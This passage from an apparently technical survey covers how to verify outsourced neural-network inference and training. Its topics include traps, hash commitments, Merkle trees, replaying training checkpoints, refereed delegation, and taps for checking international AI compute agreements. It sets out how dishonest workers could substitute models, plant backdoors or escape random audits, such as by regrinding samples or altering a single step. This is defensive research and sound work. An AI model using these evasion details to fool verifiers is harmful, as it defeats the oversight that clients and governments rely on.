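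HashCheck misses small changes to the output, which may be enough to alter the predicted label. CrossCheck makes such changes harder. The verifier gives the network a larger last layer, with 100 outputs instead of 10 in the main tests. It then secretly defines 30 sets of ten outputs and retrains the layer so that each set gives a complete answer. The worker does not know which outputs belong together, so if it changes a few of them, the sets will give different answers. The verifier takes a majority vote and rejects the result if the majority is too small.

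Comiter and colleagues tried three attacks on two image classifiers. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, CheckNet scored 0.98 and 0.99 against random outputs, 0.95 and 0.97 against outputs that the worker had altered to change the label, and 0.88 and 0.87 when the worker returned an old result computed for a different image. All the sets in an old result agree with each other, so only HashCheck can detect that the result doesn't match the image. HashCheck can only predict the output roughly, since a small network that predicted it perfectly would make the large one unnecessary.

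CheckNet covers the requests that traps leave out but checks each one less precisely. CrossCheck protects only the last layer, so if an earlier stage sends wrong activations, all the sets receive the same wrong data and may agree on a wrong answer.

### A trap scored with a tolerance

Traps can also test a worker during training. Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026), in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, does this for organizations that train a shared model without sharing their data. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them. A dishonest participant may alter its copy in order to extract information about the others' data. Kuehne-Schlinkert assumes that the server is trustworthy and has it test every participant in each round:

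1. The server combines a secret number with the number of the round and hashes the result. It uses this hash to select a batch of 16 examples, which the participants cannot predict.
2. Each participant computes the gradient for this batch, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The server computes the same gradient with the correct model.
3. Both turn their gradient into a fingerprint. They round every number in it to a multiple of 1 percent of the gradient's average size, divide the numbers into blocks of 256 and hash each block.
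4. The server calculates the block-mismatch score, which is the share of blocks whose hashes differ. It flags the participant if the score is above 0.05.

The rounding removes most of the tiny differences between honest machines. For example, if the average size is 0.002, the numbers are rounded to multiples of 0.00002, so 0.001310 and 0.001311 give the same result. Some pairs still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and one such pair changes the hash of its whole block, so the server accepts a few mismatched blocks.

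Kuehne-Schlinkert compared four computers with different processors and operating systems. The highest score between two honest machines was 0.0321. When a participant altered its model to extract information, about 18 percent of the numbers in the gradient changed and the score rose to about 0.89. In a separate test with public image data, the audit detected the attacker in all 48 cases, and the lowest attacker score was 0.65.

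The threshold of 0.05 is far below the attack scores but close to the honest maximum, which comes from only four machines. Another combination of hardware and software might exceed the threshold. Honest GPUs do so on some inputs, with scores against a CPU ranging from 0.016 to 0.868. At the upper end, they can't be distinguished from attacks. Kuehne-Schlinkert therefore requires participants to compute the test gradient on a CPU. This is practical for 16 examples and a small model, but workers who hold stages of a large language model depend on their GPUs.

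Sampling also affects the margin. A model with 26 million parameters has more than 100,000 blocks, so the server requests only 256 randomly chosen blocks. This reduces each response from 1.74 megabytes to 4.35 kilobytes and the server's work to 32 milliseconds per round. However, a participant whose true score is 0.0321 would then exceed 0.05 by chance in about 7 percent of rounds. Requesting ten times as many blocks would make such false alarms extremely rare, with responses still only about 44 kilobytes.

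Participants know when the server is testing them, whereas Petals' validators disguise their tests. A correct answer shows only that the calculation they report is right, not that anything else they run is.

### What a passed trap shows

When a worker passes a trap, the verifier knows that the worker returned the right result for that input at that time. To conclude anything about a user's request, the verifier has to assume that the worker treats traps and requests alike.

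If the worry is changed weights, it is often reasonable to assume that the provider handles traps like any other request, because a provider that has replaced a model will normally use the replacement for everything. Sensitive samples make it less likely that the replacement gives the right answers by luck. They can also reveal a trojan whose trigger the verifier does not know. In He and colleagues' test, a face classifier misidentified people only if they wore certain glasses. The test images did not need to show those glasses, because the altered weights also affected the output for other images. The verifier still has to repeat the test from time to time, since the provider can change the weights after passing it.

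Sensitive samples do not help catch a worker that keeps the right weights but alters the activations on only some requests. Worker B from the earlier example has to multiply by 4. It receives 5 in a trap and correctly returns 20, but when it later receives 5 as part of a user's request, it returns 10. Its weight is 4 both times, so a test input designed to reveal changes in the weight would not show a problem. He and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Their method verifies the model, and they rely on other tools, such as secure hardware, to verify that the provider runs it correctly.

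As with other kinds of tasks, adding traps helps against such a worker only if some of them resemble the requests it alters. The verifier can instead recompute some of the users' own requests, as the spot checks in the Token-DiFR method do, so that it doesn't have to guess which requests the worker alters.

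## Hash commitments with random audits

A worker has to commit to all of its real results before a verifier recomputes a random sample of them. It can do this with a hash function.

### Binding and hiding

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different hash. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

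The worker commits to a result by sending the verifier the result's hash. It later opens the commitment by sending the result itself. The verifier then hashes the result and compares the two hashes.

A commitment is binding if the worker cannot open it to a different value, and hiding if the verifier cannot work out the value before the worker opens it. A plain hash is binding but not always hiding. If a worker sorts photographs into ten categories and sends the hash of a label, the verifier can hash all ten labels and see which one matches. The worker can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the label before hashing it, and revealing that number only when opening the commitment.

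Binding stops a worker from changing its answers. Hiding matters only if the data is secret, as it would be for a company or government that lets a rival inspect its computers.

### A Merkle tree over eight results

A Merkle tree lets a worker commit to a million results with a single short commitment and still open each result separately. Sending a million separate hashes would take a lot of data, and if the worker hashed all the results together, it would have to send all of them to open one.

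The worker hashes its results in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only one hash is left, the root. To do this by hand, take a toy hash function: multiply the first number by 31 and the second by 17, add the products and keep the last two digits. For 12 and 7, the sum is 372 + 119 = 491, so the hash is 91. Eight results then give this tree:

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
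| Results | 12, 7, 30, 5, 9, 21, 14, 2 |
| Hashes of pairs of results | 91, 15, 36, 68 |
| Hashes of pairs of hashes | 76, 72 |
| Root | 80 |

The worker sends only the root, 80. If the verifier later asks for the third result, the worker sends 30, along with 5, 91 and 72, which the verifier needs to compute the root. The verifier hashes 30 and 5 to get 15, then 91 and 15 to get 76, then 76 and 72 to get 80. This matches the root, so the verifier accepts that 30 was the third result when the worker committed. If the worker sends 31 instead, the verifier gets 46, then 3, then 17, and rejects it.

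With the toy function, a worker can replace 30 with 31 and hide the change by also replacing the neighboring 5 with 62. The hash of 31 and 62 is still 15, so the root stays the same. With a real hash function, the worker has no practical way to find such a replacement.

Real systems usually also hash each result by itself before pairing, because results can be long. With a million results, each opening needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and doubling the number of results adds only one more hash. In *Outsourcing Computation* (2019), which uses Merkle trees to check programs run by two paid workers, the time to check one item grows with the logarithm of the size of the computation.

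### Commit, then sample

In 2004, Du, Jia, Mangal and Murugesan combined Merkle trees with random checks in a scheme for distributed computing. Murugesan and Du, in *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, describe how it works. Suppose the worker has to compute a function f for n inputs:

1. The worker computes all n results.
2. It builds a Merkle tree over them and sends the root to the verifier.
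3. The verifier picks m positions at random and sends them to the worker.
4. For each position, the worker sends its result and the hashes that lead from there to the root.
5. The verifier checks that these lead to the root, then computes f for the same inputs and compares the results.

Let r be the share of the results that the worker really computed, and q the chance that a made-up result happens to be right. Each sampled result is genuine with probability r. With probability 1 − r it is made up, and then it passes only if the guess was right. If the verifier picks each position independently, the worker passes all m checks with probability

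(r + (1 − r)q)ᵐ

Suppose the answers are yes or no, so q is 0.5, and the worker does 80 percent of the work. It passes each check with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. It escapes detection 12 percent of the time with 20 samples and 0.5 percent of the time with 50.

This is the same formula as for known-answer traps, with 1 − r as the share of falsified tasks, so the samples detect rare cheating no better than the same number of traps.

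A failed check can also cost the worker its payment for the whole batch. TIG's *Probabilistic Verification* describes a system now in use, in which participants submit batches of solutions and open randomly chosen ones with Merkle proofs. If half the solutions in a batch are fake, three samples detect the fraud 87.5 percent of the time. The cheater does half the work but can expect only an eighth of the full payment, which is a quarter of what an honest participant earns for the same effort. In general, a worker that does a share r of the work and is checked on m samples earns rᵐ⁻¹ times the honest rate, assuming that it can't guess answers and that a failed check cancels the payment. With two or more samples, cheating therefore earns less than honest work for the same effort, though this wouldn't deter a saboteur who doesn't care about the payment.

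Murugesan and Du applied the scheme to drug discovery, where a computer tries many ways of fitting a molecule onto a protein and scores each one. In one program, a task produced 10 billion scores, and sending them all to the verifier for sampling would have taken 20 gigabytes. With a Merkle tree, sending 1,000 samples took 0.53 megabytes, and the verifier had to recompute only one score in 10 million.

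A thousand samples are more than enough to catch a machine that skips work, but a saboteur who wants to hide the best match needs to change only one score, which the samples will almost certainly miss.

Goodrich objects that sampling places a heavy burden on the verifier, who must redo some of every worker's tasks. The burden is tiny for the molecules, because a sample is one score out of billions, but it is larger when each sample is a long conversation with a language model.

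### Why the sample comes after the commitment

If the verifier announced the sample before the worker committed to its results, the worker could compute only the sampled results, fill the rest of the tree with random numbers and pass every check. With a sample of 50 from a million tasks, the worker would do 0.005 percent of the work.

The verifier's choice of positions must also be unpredictable. This is a problem when the two sides want to avoid the extra round of messages, as in a non-interactive version of the scheme that Murugesan and Du mention. The usual solution is to calculate the positions from the root, for example by hashing it. The worker then cannot know the positions before its tree is complete, but it can build more than one tree. If the sample includes a made-up result, the worker can change another made-up result to get a new root and a new sample, and try again.

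In a non-interactive scheme, a worker that did 90 percent of the work would need about 194 attempts on average to pass 50 checks. For each attempt, it has to update only the hashes between one result and the root, about 20 for a million results, so the whole search takes a few thousand hashes, or a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. The scheme therefore needs many more checks. With 1,000 of them, the same worker's chance of passing in each attempt would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. The verifier can also require a hash function for choosing the positions that is slow enough to make searching take longer than doing the work.

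### A commitment to a wrong result

The worker could have made up all eight numbers in the tree above. The root would still be 80, and every opening would still match it. A commitment proves only that the worker hasn't changed a value since committing to it. The verifier learns whether the value is right only in the last step, when it computes f itself.

If a worker runs a smaller language model than the client paid for and commits to all its activations, the commitment is still valid. Unless someone recomputes part of the work with the right model, the client has an unalterable record of the wrong computation. This risk is easy to overlook in systems that publish many hashes and signatures.

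The record does help with attribution. If the worker signs the root with a key that only it holds, it cannot later claim to have sent something else. The verifier can show anyone the signed root, the opened result and the correct value, and that person can check all three without trusting the verifier.

### Committing to activations

A worker running one stage of a neural network can commit to the activations it passes on. For a 500-token text with 12,288 activations per token, that is about 6 million numbers, or 12 megabytes. The root is still only 32 bytes, and opening one number takes 23 hashes. During training, a worker can also commit to saved copies of the weights, as in the proof-of-learning method.

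A molecule score depends only on its own input, so the verifier can recompute it without recomputing any others. An activation at the end of a stage, however, depends on nearly everything the stage computed for that token and, through the stored values for earlier tokens, on the preceding text. The verifier may therefore have to run most of the stage to recompute one number.

Honest machines round differently, and a difference in the last digit of one number would change the root. The verifier therefore can't build its own tree and compare the roots. The worker has to reveal the actual numbers, so that the verifier can see how far they are from its own. The check of those numbers against the worker's root can still be exact, because the worker produced both.

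Three recent designs aim to reduce the work of recomputation. VeriLLM efficiently replays the whole text, a protocol by Anchuri and others recomputes a few neurons, and TensorCommitments is meant to avoid replay.

### VeriLLM

In VeriLLM, by Wang and colleagues, each worker builds a Merkle tree over the activations at the end of its stage and signs the root. The system records the signatures on a blockchain, a public record that no single participant can alter.

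In VeriLLM, other workers verify the answer after it is complete. They replay the whole text as one prefill, then compare a random sample of the activations with the committed values that the original worker reveals. Sampling saves little computation, since the verifiers recompute everything anyway, but it reduces the data that the parties have to publish from millions of activations to a few numbers.

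Checking a few numbers is enough to detect a substituted model, because substitution changes nearly all the activations. A small sample is less likely to catch a worker that alters only a handful of values. If 100 of the 6 million numbers from a stage are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will include at least one of them less than 2 percent of the time. Any change that seriously affected the answer would also make the activations in later stages differ from the replay. The verifiers would have to work backward from those stages to find the worker responsible.

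A verifier cannot approve a result without replaying the computation, because it must also submit its own values for the sampled activations. The protocol makes verifiers commit to their values before anyone reveals any, so they cannot copy each other. A program on the blockchain then compares the values, using tolerances that Wang and colleagues set by experiments on real hardware.

The protocol must also prevent anyone from controlling the choice of sample. It uses a verifiable random function, which lets the holder of a secret key produce an unpredictable number and prove that it was computed correctly. This stops the scheduler, which assigns the work, from steering the sample away from a colluding worker's errors. The protocol selects verifiers the same way.

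If several verifiers each replay the whole text, the cost is several times Wang and colleagues' optimistic estimate of 1 percent.

VeriLLM also assumes that most verifiers in the network are honest. A small random group can still have a dishonest majority. If 30 percent of all verifiers are dishonest, this happens in 16 percent of groups of five. Anyone who disagrees with a group's decision can therefore ask for a second, newly drawn group. The chance that both groups have a dishonest majority is about 2.7 percent.

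Wang and colleagues argue that one such appeal is enough, because verifiers who expect the second group to be honest will vote honestly in the first. As with workers, these incentives do not deter verifiers who want to do damage.

### Random paths through an execution trace

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid replaying the network. The server commits to its entire execution trace, meaning the activation of every neuron in every layer. The client then checks a few neurons, for which it needs only the formula

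aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the neuron's activation, the aᵢ are the activations that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are their weights, and φ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron has two inputs, 4 and 2, with weights 0.5 and 3, its activation should be 0.5 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 8, and the neuron passes if the server committed to that value.

The obvious plan would be to check neurons at random throughout the network. In experiments, however, Anchuri and colleagues found that the traces of a wrong model typically showed discrepancies only in the late layers. A random check in an early layer would probably pass even though the final output was wrong. They therefore check a path from the output back to the input:

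1. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer.
2. The server opens that neuron's activation and all the activations that feed into it.
3. The client recomputes the neuron with the correct weights and rejects the answer if the result doesn't match.
4. The client picks one of the neurons that feed into it and repeats the check there, until it reaches the input.

The path ends at the input, which the server cannot falsify because the client supplied it. The client does not need to store the whole model. It can hold a commitment to the correct weights and have the server open the weights the client needs.

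Because the client recomputes each neuron from the server's own activations, small rounding differences do not build up from layer to layer, as they do when a verifier replays the whole network. If a check fails, the client also knows exactly which neuron was wrong.

The server produces its proof in milliseconds, whereas full cryptographic proofs, which cover every step of the computation, take minutes for large models. The openings are somewhat larger than those proofs and reveal some of the model's activations and weights to the client. A company that wants to keep its weights secret would need additional cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs.

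The guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, is much narrower than that of a full proof. It covers only the case where a server substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently from the right one. It assumes what they call trace separation, meaning that if two models give clearly different outputs, their activations also differ in enough places for a random path to find a mismatch. In their experiments on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the test never missed a substitution when the models behaved very differently. The guarantee does not cover a lightly quantized copy that gives almost the same answers.

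A server could run the right model but tamper with it along the way. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging a trace. In one, the server started from the false output it wanted and used optimization to search for activations that would pass the checks. In another, it calculated backward through the layers. These attempts failed, and the researchers conjecture that forging is hard in general.

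In a simpler attack, the server changes one activation in a layer of 4,096 neurons and computes everything after that correctly from the changed value. Only the altered neuron is inconsistent with its inputs. If the client picks each step of a path with equal probability, each path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of checking that neuron, and the client would need about 19,000 paths to find the change with 99 percent probability. One changed activation often doesn't affect the answer, but the server can make the change as large as it likes. The method is therefore more convincing against substitution, where a provider has to avoid detection over thousands of requests, than against a saboteur who wants to alter the answer to one.

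### TensorCommitments

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) aims to let a client without a powerful computer check a language model. In one example, a hospital workstation sends a patient's record to a cloud service and gets back a diagnosis with a short commitment to all the activations. The workstation should not have to run the model or see all its internal values.

Their commitments use polynomials in place of hashes. Suppose the worker has three activations, 2, 5 and 10, at positions 1, 2 and 3. The polynomial f(x) = x² + 1 goes through all three. To commit, the worker evaluates f at a secret point τ. A trusted party chooses τ beforehand and publishes it only in a disguised form, which the worker can calculate with but cannot read.

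To open position 2, the worker has to show that f(2) = 5. If this is true, then f(x) − 5 is divisible by x − 2:

(x² + 1 − 5) / (x − 2) = x + 2

The worker sends the value of x + 2 at the secret point τ, also in disguised form. If τ is 10, the committed value is 101 and the value of x + 2 is 12. The verifier checks that 101 − 5 = (10 − 2) × 12, and both sides are 96. A mathematical operation called a pairing lets the verifier check this without learning τ.

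To claim 6, a worker would need a number that gives 101 − 6 = 95 when multiplied by 8. If it knew that τ was 10, it could send 11.875. The scheme is therefore binding only if the trusted party keeps τ secret or destroys it, whereas Merkle trees need no trusted setup.

Fitting one long polynomial to millions of activations would take too long. Activations come in tables with several dimensions, such as layers and tokens, so Baser and colleagues use polynomials with several variables. In their test, fitting 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds in a single row and 0.125 seconds in a square grid. The resulting commitments form a tree they call a Terkle tree.

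Checking a Terkle tree with 16.8 million entries reportedly takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 17 seconds for a Merkle tree. But each Merkle node in this comparison has 64 branches, so an opening needs 63 neighboring hashes at each of four levels, or 252 in total. A Merkle tree with two branches per node needs only 24 hashes for the same number of entries, so the advantage over an ordinary Merkle tree is probably much smaller.

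For Llama 2, the method adds only 0.97 percent to the worker's computing time, and the verifier's checks take 0.12 percent as long as the original run. The verifier needs no GPU, whereas TOPLOC, an earlier method based on a compact summary of the last layer's activations, requires the verifier to run the model again.

The saving comes from leaving out the step that would establish correctness. The verifier selects layers using a score of how much each one matters to the output, asks for values from those layers, and checks that the worker opens them consistently. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that these checks "do not establish provenance", meaning that they do not show which computation produced the values. A worker that ran a smaller model could commit to that model's activations and open them without a mismatch. The client still needs something to compare the opened values with to know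 whether they are right.

Baser and colleagues report that TensorCommitments is up to 48 percent more robust to tailored attacks than the best earlier method that needs a GPU. However, its limit on the chance of accepting a wrong answer is statistical and depends on which values the verifier requests. An attacker who can predict that the verifier will check the most important layers can tamper with the others. TensorCommitments is best understood as an efficient way to record activations for a verifier to audit later.

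### Data-center traffic and international agreements

A government may want to check work that it did not order. If the United States and China agreed to limit certain kinds of AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want to hand over its models or its users' data. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposes a system for providing that evidence without handing over either.

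The system would use network taps, simple devices that copy the data passing through a data center's cables. The data center's owner stores the copies, and the other government receives only signed hashes of them. Later, that government picks a random subset of the hashes, and the owner has to enter the matching data into a secure, isolated set of computers on the site. These computers replay the recorded work and release only a result in an agreed format, such as whether the work used an approved model. The confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.

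Here the commitment has to be hiding as well as binding. Otherwise, an inspector could guess a likely request, find its hash in the list, and learn what the data center had been doing.

In the other designs, the worker decides what goes into the tree. A tap instead hashes whatever crosses the cable, so the owner cannot commit to an invented record while sending something else. This works only if nobody has tampered with the tap. Cankaya therefore suggests building each tap out of several minimal devices from different suppliers and comparing their hashes. Guards, cameras and inspections would protect the cables and taps.

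The hashes still do not show what the machines did with the data, because a slightly different model might produce the same text from the same request. Cankaya suggests also recording hashes or other summaries of the activations. The verifying government would supply random numbers for calculating these summaries, so that the owner couldn't prepare the summaries in advance.

Replaying a small sample of tasks can reveal a large violation. If inspectors replay one recorded task in 10,000, a forbidden project with 50,000 tasks has a 0.7 percent chance of escaping detection, while one with 1,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance. Cankaya argues that this may be acceptable, because a government that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid being caught even once. Cheating is unattractive if the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is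 100 times the gain, a detection probability just above 1 percent is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a government that expected a decisive military advantage from a secret project might accept a much higher chance of being caught.

Sampling also covers only what the taps record. A computer with no tap on its cables produces no hashes, so no sample can include its work. To find hidden work, Cankaya would add physical monitoring, account for each machine's computing capacity, and have machines wipe their memory.

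A mismatch between a record and its replay could come from cheating, a hardware fault or an error in the inspection software. A cheater could escape detection if inspectors dismissed mismatches as malfunctions, but false alarms would soon destroy the agreement if they treated every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and to agree on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, but does not specify the procedure. The proposal is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to look for flaws before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

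## Replaying training checkpoints and settling disputes

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. If a worker falsifies one step, all later steps build on the wrong weights, even if the worker computes those steps correctly. A verifier who replays one of those correctly computed steps from the worker's own weights will find nothing wrong.

A worker can commit to its training by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, at regular intervals and publishing a hash of each one, usually through a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a segment between two neighboring checkpoints, replays its training steps and compares the result with the second checkpoint. Each segment must start from the weights where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the delivered model. Otherwise a worker could reveal segments from an honest run and deliver a different model.

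As with other tasks, random replay will probably miss a worker that cheats only once. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2020), in *GOAT*, note that an attacker could in theory succeed by altering one update. They therefore use a secure area inside the processor to clip the gradients, limiting each number to a narrow range before it changes the weights. An attacker then has to alter many steps to plant a backdoor, which gives the secure area more chances to catch the tampering when it checks random steps. Training ran 2 to 20 times as fast as it would have entirely inside the secure area, with enough checks to have a 99.9 percent chance of catching the backdoor attacks they tried.

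### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that a worker keep a log from which others can replay its training. The log contains the weights after every k steps, a list of the training examples used in each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The list is necessary because training on the same examples in a different order produces different weights.

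The verifier then works through the log:

1. It checks the initial weights. If the worker says they were random, a statistical test can show whether they fit the distribution it names. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof, so that nobody can start from a stolen model and claim to have trained it.
2. For each epoch, or pass through the training data, it measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints and selects the segments with the largest moves.
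3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment and repeats the k steps on the logged examples.
4. It measures the distance d between its own final weights W′ and the logged weights W, and accepts the segment if d(W′, W) ≤ δ.

Jia and colleagues select the largest weight updates because honest updates tend to be small, and because they expect errors from a worker's shortcuts to be easiest to see in the large ones.

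To allow for rounding, the threshold δ must be larger than any distance between honest replays, but smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Jia and colleagues measured replay error as a fraction of the second distance. For a small image classifier, replaying a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run of 78,000 steps gave an error of about 0.95, even with the same initial weights and the same examples in the same order, so an honest copy ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced this error only to about 0.57. The verifier therefore has to replay short segments, each starting from a logged checkpoint.

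Shorter segments take up more storage. Many engineers already save a checkpoint once per epoch, and Jia and colleagues found that the error over one epoch was still well below 1. But if each segment is a whole epoch, replaying one segment per epoch repeats the entire training. Their run had 390 steps per epoch. With a checkpoint every 39 steps, the verifier could replay one segment per epoch using a tenth of the original computation, but the worker would have to store 2,000 checkpoints instead of 200.

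Later papers showed that a worker can satisfy the thresholds without training honestly, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) note in *SciCheck*.

### ReplayAudit

A verifier can avoid thresholds by requiring an exact match. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) does this for fine-tuning with LoRA, which keeps a language model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

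The worker commits to a record of every step and saves a checkpoint every few steps. When training ends, the worker fixes the records by publishing a hash that covers all of them. The verifier chooses which steps to check only after the hash is published. For each one, it restores the last checkpoint before that step, replays the training through that step and compares the result with the worker's record bit by bit.

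Each checkpoint includes the weights, the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data, so that training can be replayed exactly. The optimizer uses the running averages when it turns gradients into weight changes, so a replay that starts without them ends at different weights.

The verifier also needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the worker. With both the same, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. The GPU had to do its arithmetic in a fixed order, which is slower. Together with the record-keeping, this made training a 7-billion-parameter model take 13 to 50 percent longer, depending on the length of the texts. The slowdown affects every step an honest worker runs, whether or not anyone audits it.

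In one test, the researchers trained such a model for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false report of weight movement at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The verifier drew ten steps to check. The first seven passed, but the eighth, step 35, failed because the worker had reported a movement of zero and the replay gave 0.085. Training had taken 363 seconds, and the audit took about 145 seconds even though it stopped early. Much of the work was replaying the steps leading up to the selected ones.

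To reduce the number of checks, Xia and colleagues rank the steps by how unusual their reported loss and weight changes are. They draw about 80 percent of the sample from the top 15 percent of the ranking and the rest from the remaining steps. The table shows how many of 100 steps the verifier had to select to have at least a 90 percent chance of including an altered one, and how the ranking changed the time for a full audit.

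| Alteration | Random selection | Selection with ranking | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Update skipped in 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The ranking made the last audit slower because none of the skipped updates looked unusual. Xia and colleagues also chose the sample sizes knowing which steps they had altered, which a real verifier would not know. The ranking relies on numbers the worker reports, so the savings are least certain against a worker that knows how the audit works.

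ReplayAudit suits a client who rents GPUs of a known type and can show the verifier the model and the data. It is a poor fit for volunteers whose machines vary widely.

### SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues designed SciCheck for scientists who verify each other's training runs. It accepts small differences between machines and combines two checks.

For the first check, the verifier trains its own model with the same settings and records gradient statistics at every step. A program trained on these records judges whether the worker's statistics look like those of honest training. The most useful statistic is the effective signal, which is the square of the gradient's average entry divided by the average of its squared entries. If a worker flips the sign of a share s of the entries, the squares stay the same but the average shrinks, so the effective signal falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest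 value. Flipping 10 percent of the signs reduces it to 64 percent, and flipping 30 percent to 16 percent. SciCheck rejects a run whose effective signal is less than 40 percent of the verifier's.

The second check is a replay of ten random segments of 50 steps each. The error for a segment is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the committed starting point, w′ the committed end point and ŵ the end point of the replay. If the replay moves the weights by a distance of 2 and ends 0.01 away from the worker's result, the error is 0.005. If the worker did nothing and committed the same weights twice, the error is 1. The verifier sets the tolerance by replaying segments of its own run and multiplying the largest error by ten.

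Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of network with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some workers flipped signs, some trained on false labels, and others skipped the last part of training and made up the records for it. The researchers scored SciCheck by F1, which combines the share of cheating runs it rejected with the share of rejected runs that were cheating. A perfect score is 1, and rejecting every run would have scored 0.40.

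| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for physics data | 0.966 | 0% |
| Classifier for photos of cats and dogs | 0.906 | 4.4% |
| Autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input | 0.976 | 0% |

Replay accounted for nearly all of the detection. On its own, it scored the same as the combined checks on two of the networks and slightly better on the photo classifier, where the effective-signal check added false alarms. The statistics did not help detect made-up records, because the workers had copied the statistics in those records from genuine training.

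The cheating runs that SciCheck missed all had made-up records. When the worker skipped a tenth of the training, SciCheck accepted 31 to 47 percent of the runs, depending on the network. The expected figure is about 35 percent, which is the probability that ten random segments all come from the honest part (0.9¹⁰). Replaying 29 segments would raise the detection rate to 95 percent. But if a worker tampered with just one segment, for instance to plant a backdoor, replaying ten segments would have only a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of detecting it.

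The photo classifier also shows the risk of a loose tolerance. Its GPU computations were not exactly repeatable, so the verifier's tolerance rose as high as 0.84 in some runs. In one case, a worker computed only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed because its error of 0.58 was below that run's tolerance of 0.65.

Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because the statistical check requires the verifier's own training run. Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. These models are thousands of times smaller than those in ReplayAudit, so the results are little evidence of how well the tolerance would work for a large language model.

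A client without suitable hardware can have other workers do the replay. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) send random training segments to several cloud providers and measure the distances between the models they return. Honest providers return models that are close together, while a provider that plants a backdoor returns one that differs. When half of the providers planted backdoors, the method correctly identified 99.6 percent of them. It assumes that the providers do not collude and that no two plant the same backdoor.

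### Bisecting a dispute

A client can check every step by having two workers do the entire training and comparing their final weights. If the weights differ, a referee can find out who is wrong by recomputing only one step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs.

Suppose the correct computation starts with 2, and each step doubles the number and subtracts 1. Worker A does this correctly, and worker B makes a mistake in step 6:

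| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
| Worker B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 33 | 66 | 131 | 261 |

B did steps 7 and 8 correctly, starting from its own wrong number. A referee who recomputed either of them from B's records would find no fault. Instead, the dispute goes like this:

1. Each worker commits to its whole list, called a trace, by sending the referee a Merkle root.
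2. The referee asks both for their number after step 4, halfway through. Both open 17, so the difference must arise later.
3. It asks for the number after step 6. A opens 65 and B opens 66, so the difference arises in step 5 or 6.
4. It asks for the number after step 5. Both open 33, which leaves step 6.
5. The referee computes step 6 itself: 2 × 33 − 1 = 65. B is wrong.

The referee has redone one step out of eight. The workers agreed on the number before this step and disagreed on the number after it, so at least one of them computed the step incorrectly. An honest worker cannot lose, because the referee will get the same result. The commitments prevent either worker from changing the numbers it reported once it sees which step the search is approaching. Refereeing also solves the attribution problem in the scheme of Lu and colleagues, where the verifier could not tell whether B had cheated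 or C had falsely accused it.

Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so eight steps take three rounds and a million take 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The Merkle openings from both workers come to about 27 kilobytes.

### Verde

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to neural networks. The first problem was the size of the states. In the example above, the state after each step is one number, but in training it includes all the weights and the optimizer's averages. Hashing this state takes about 15 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters, so hashing it after each of a million steps, one at a time, would take almost six months.

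Verde's workers therefore hash only some of the states at first and fill in the rest if there is a dispute. Suppose they save 100 checkpoints during a million steps, one every 10,000. The search then takes three rounds:

1. Both workers send their 100 hashes. The referee finds the first that differs, which narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps.
2. The workers rerun those 10,000 steps and send a hash after every 100.
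3. They rerun the 100 steps that remain and send a hash after each one, which identifies the step.

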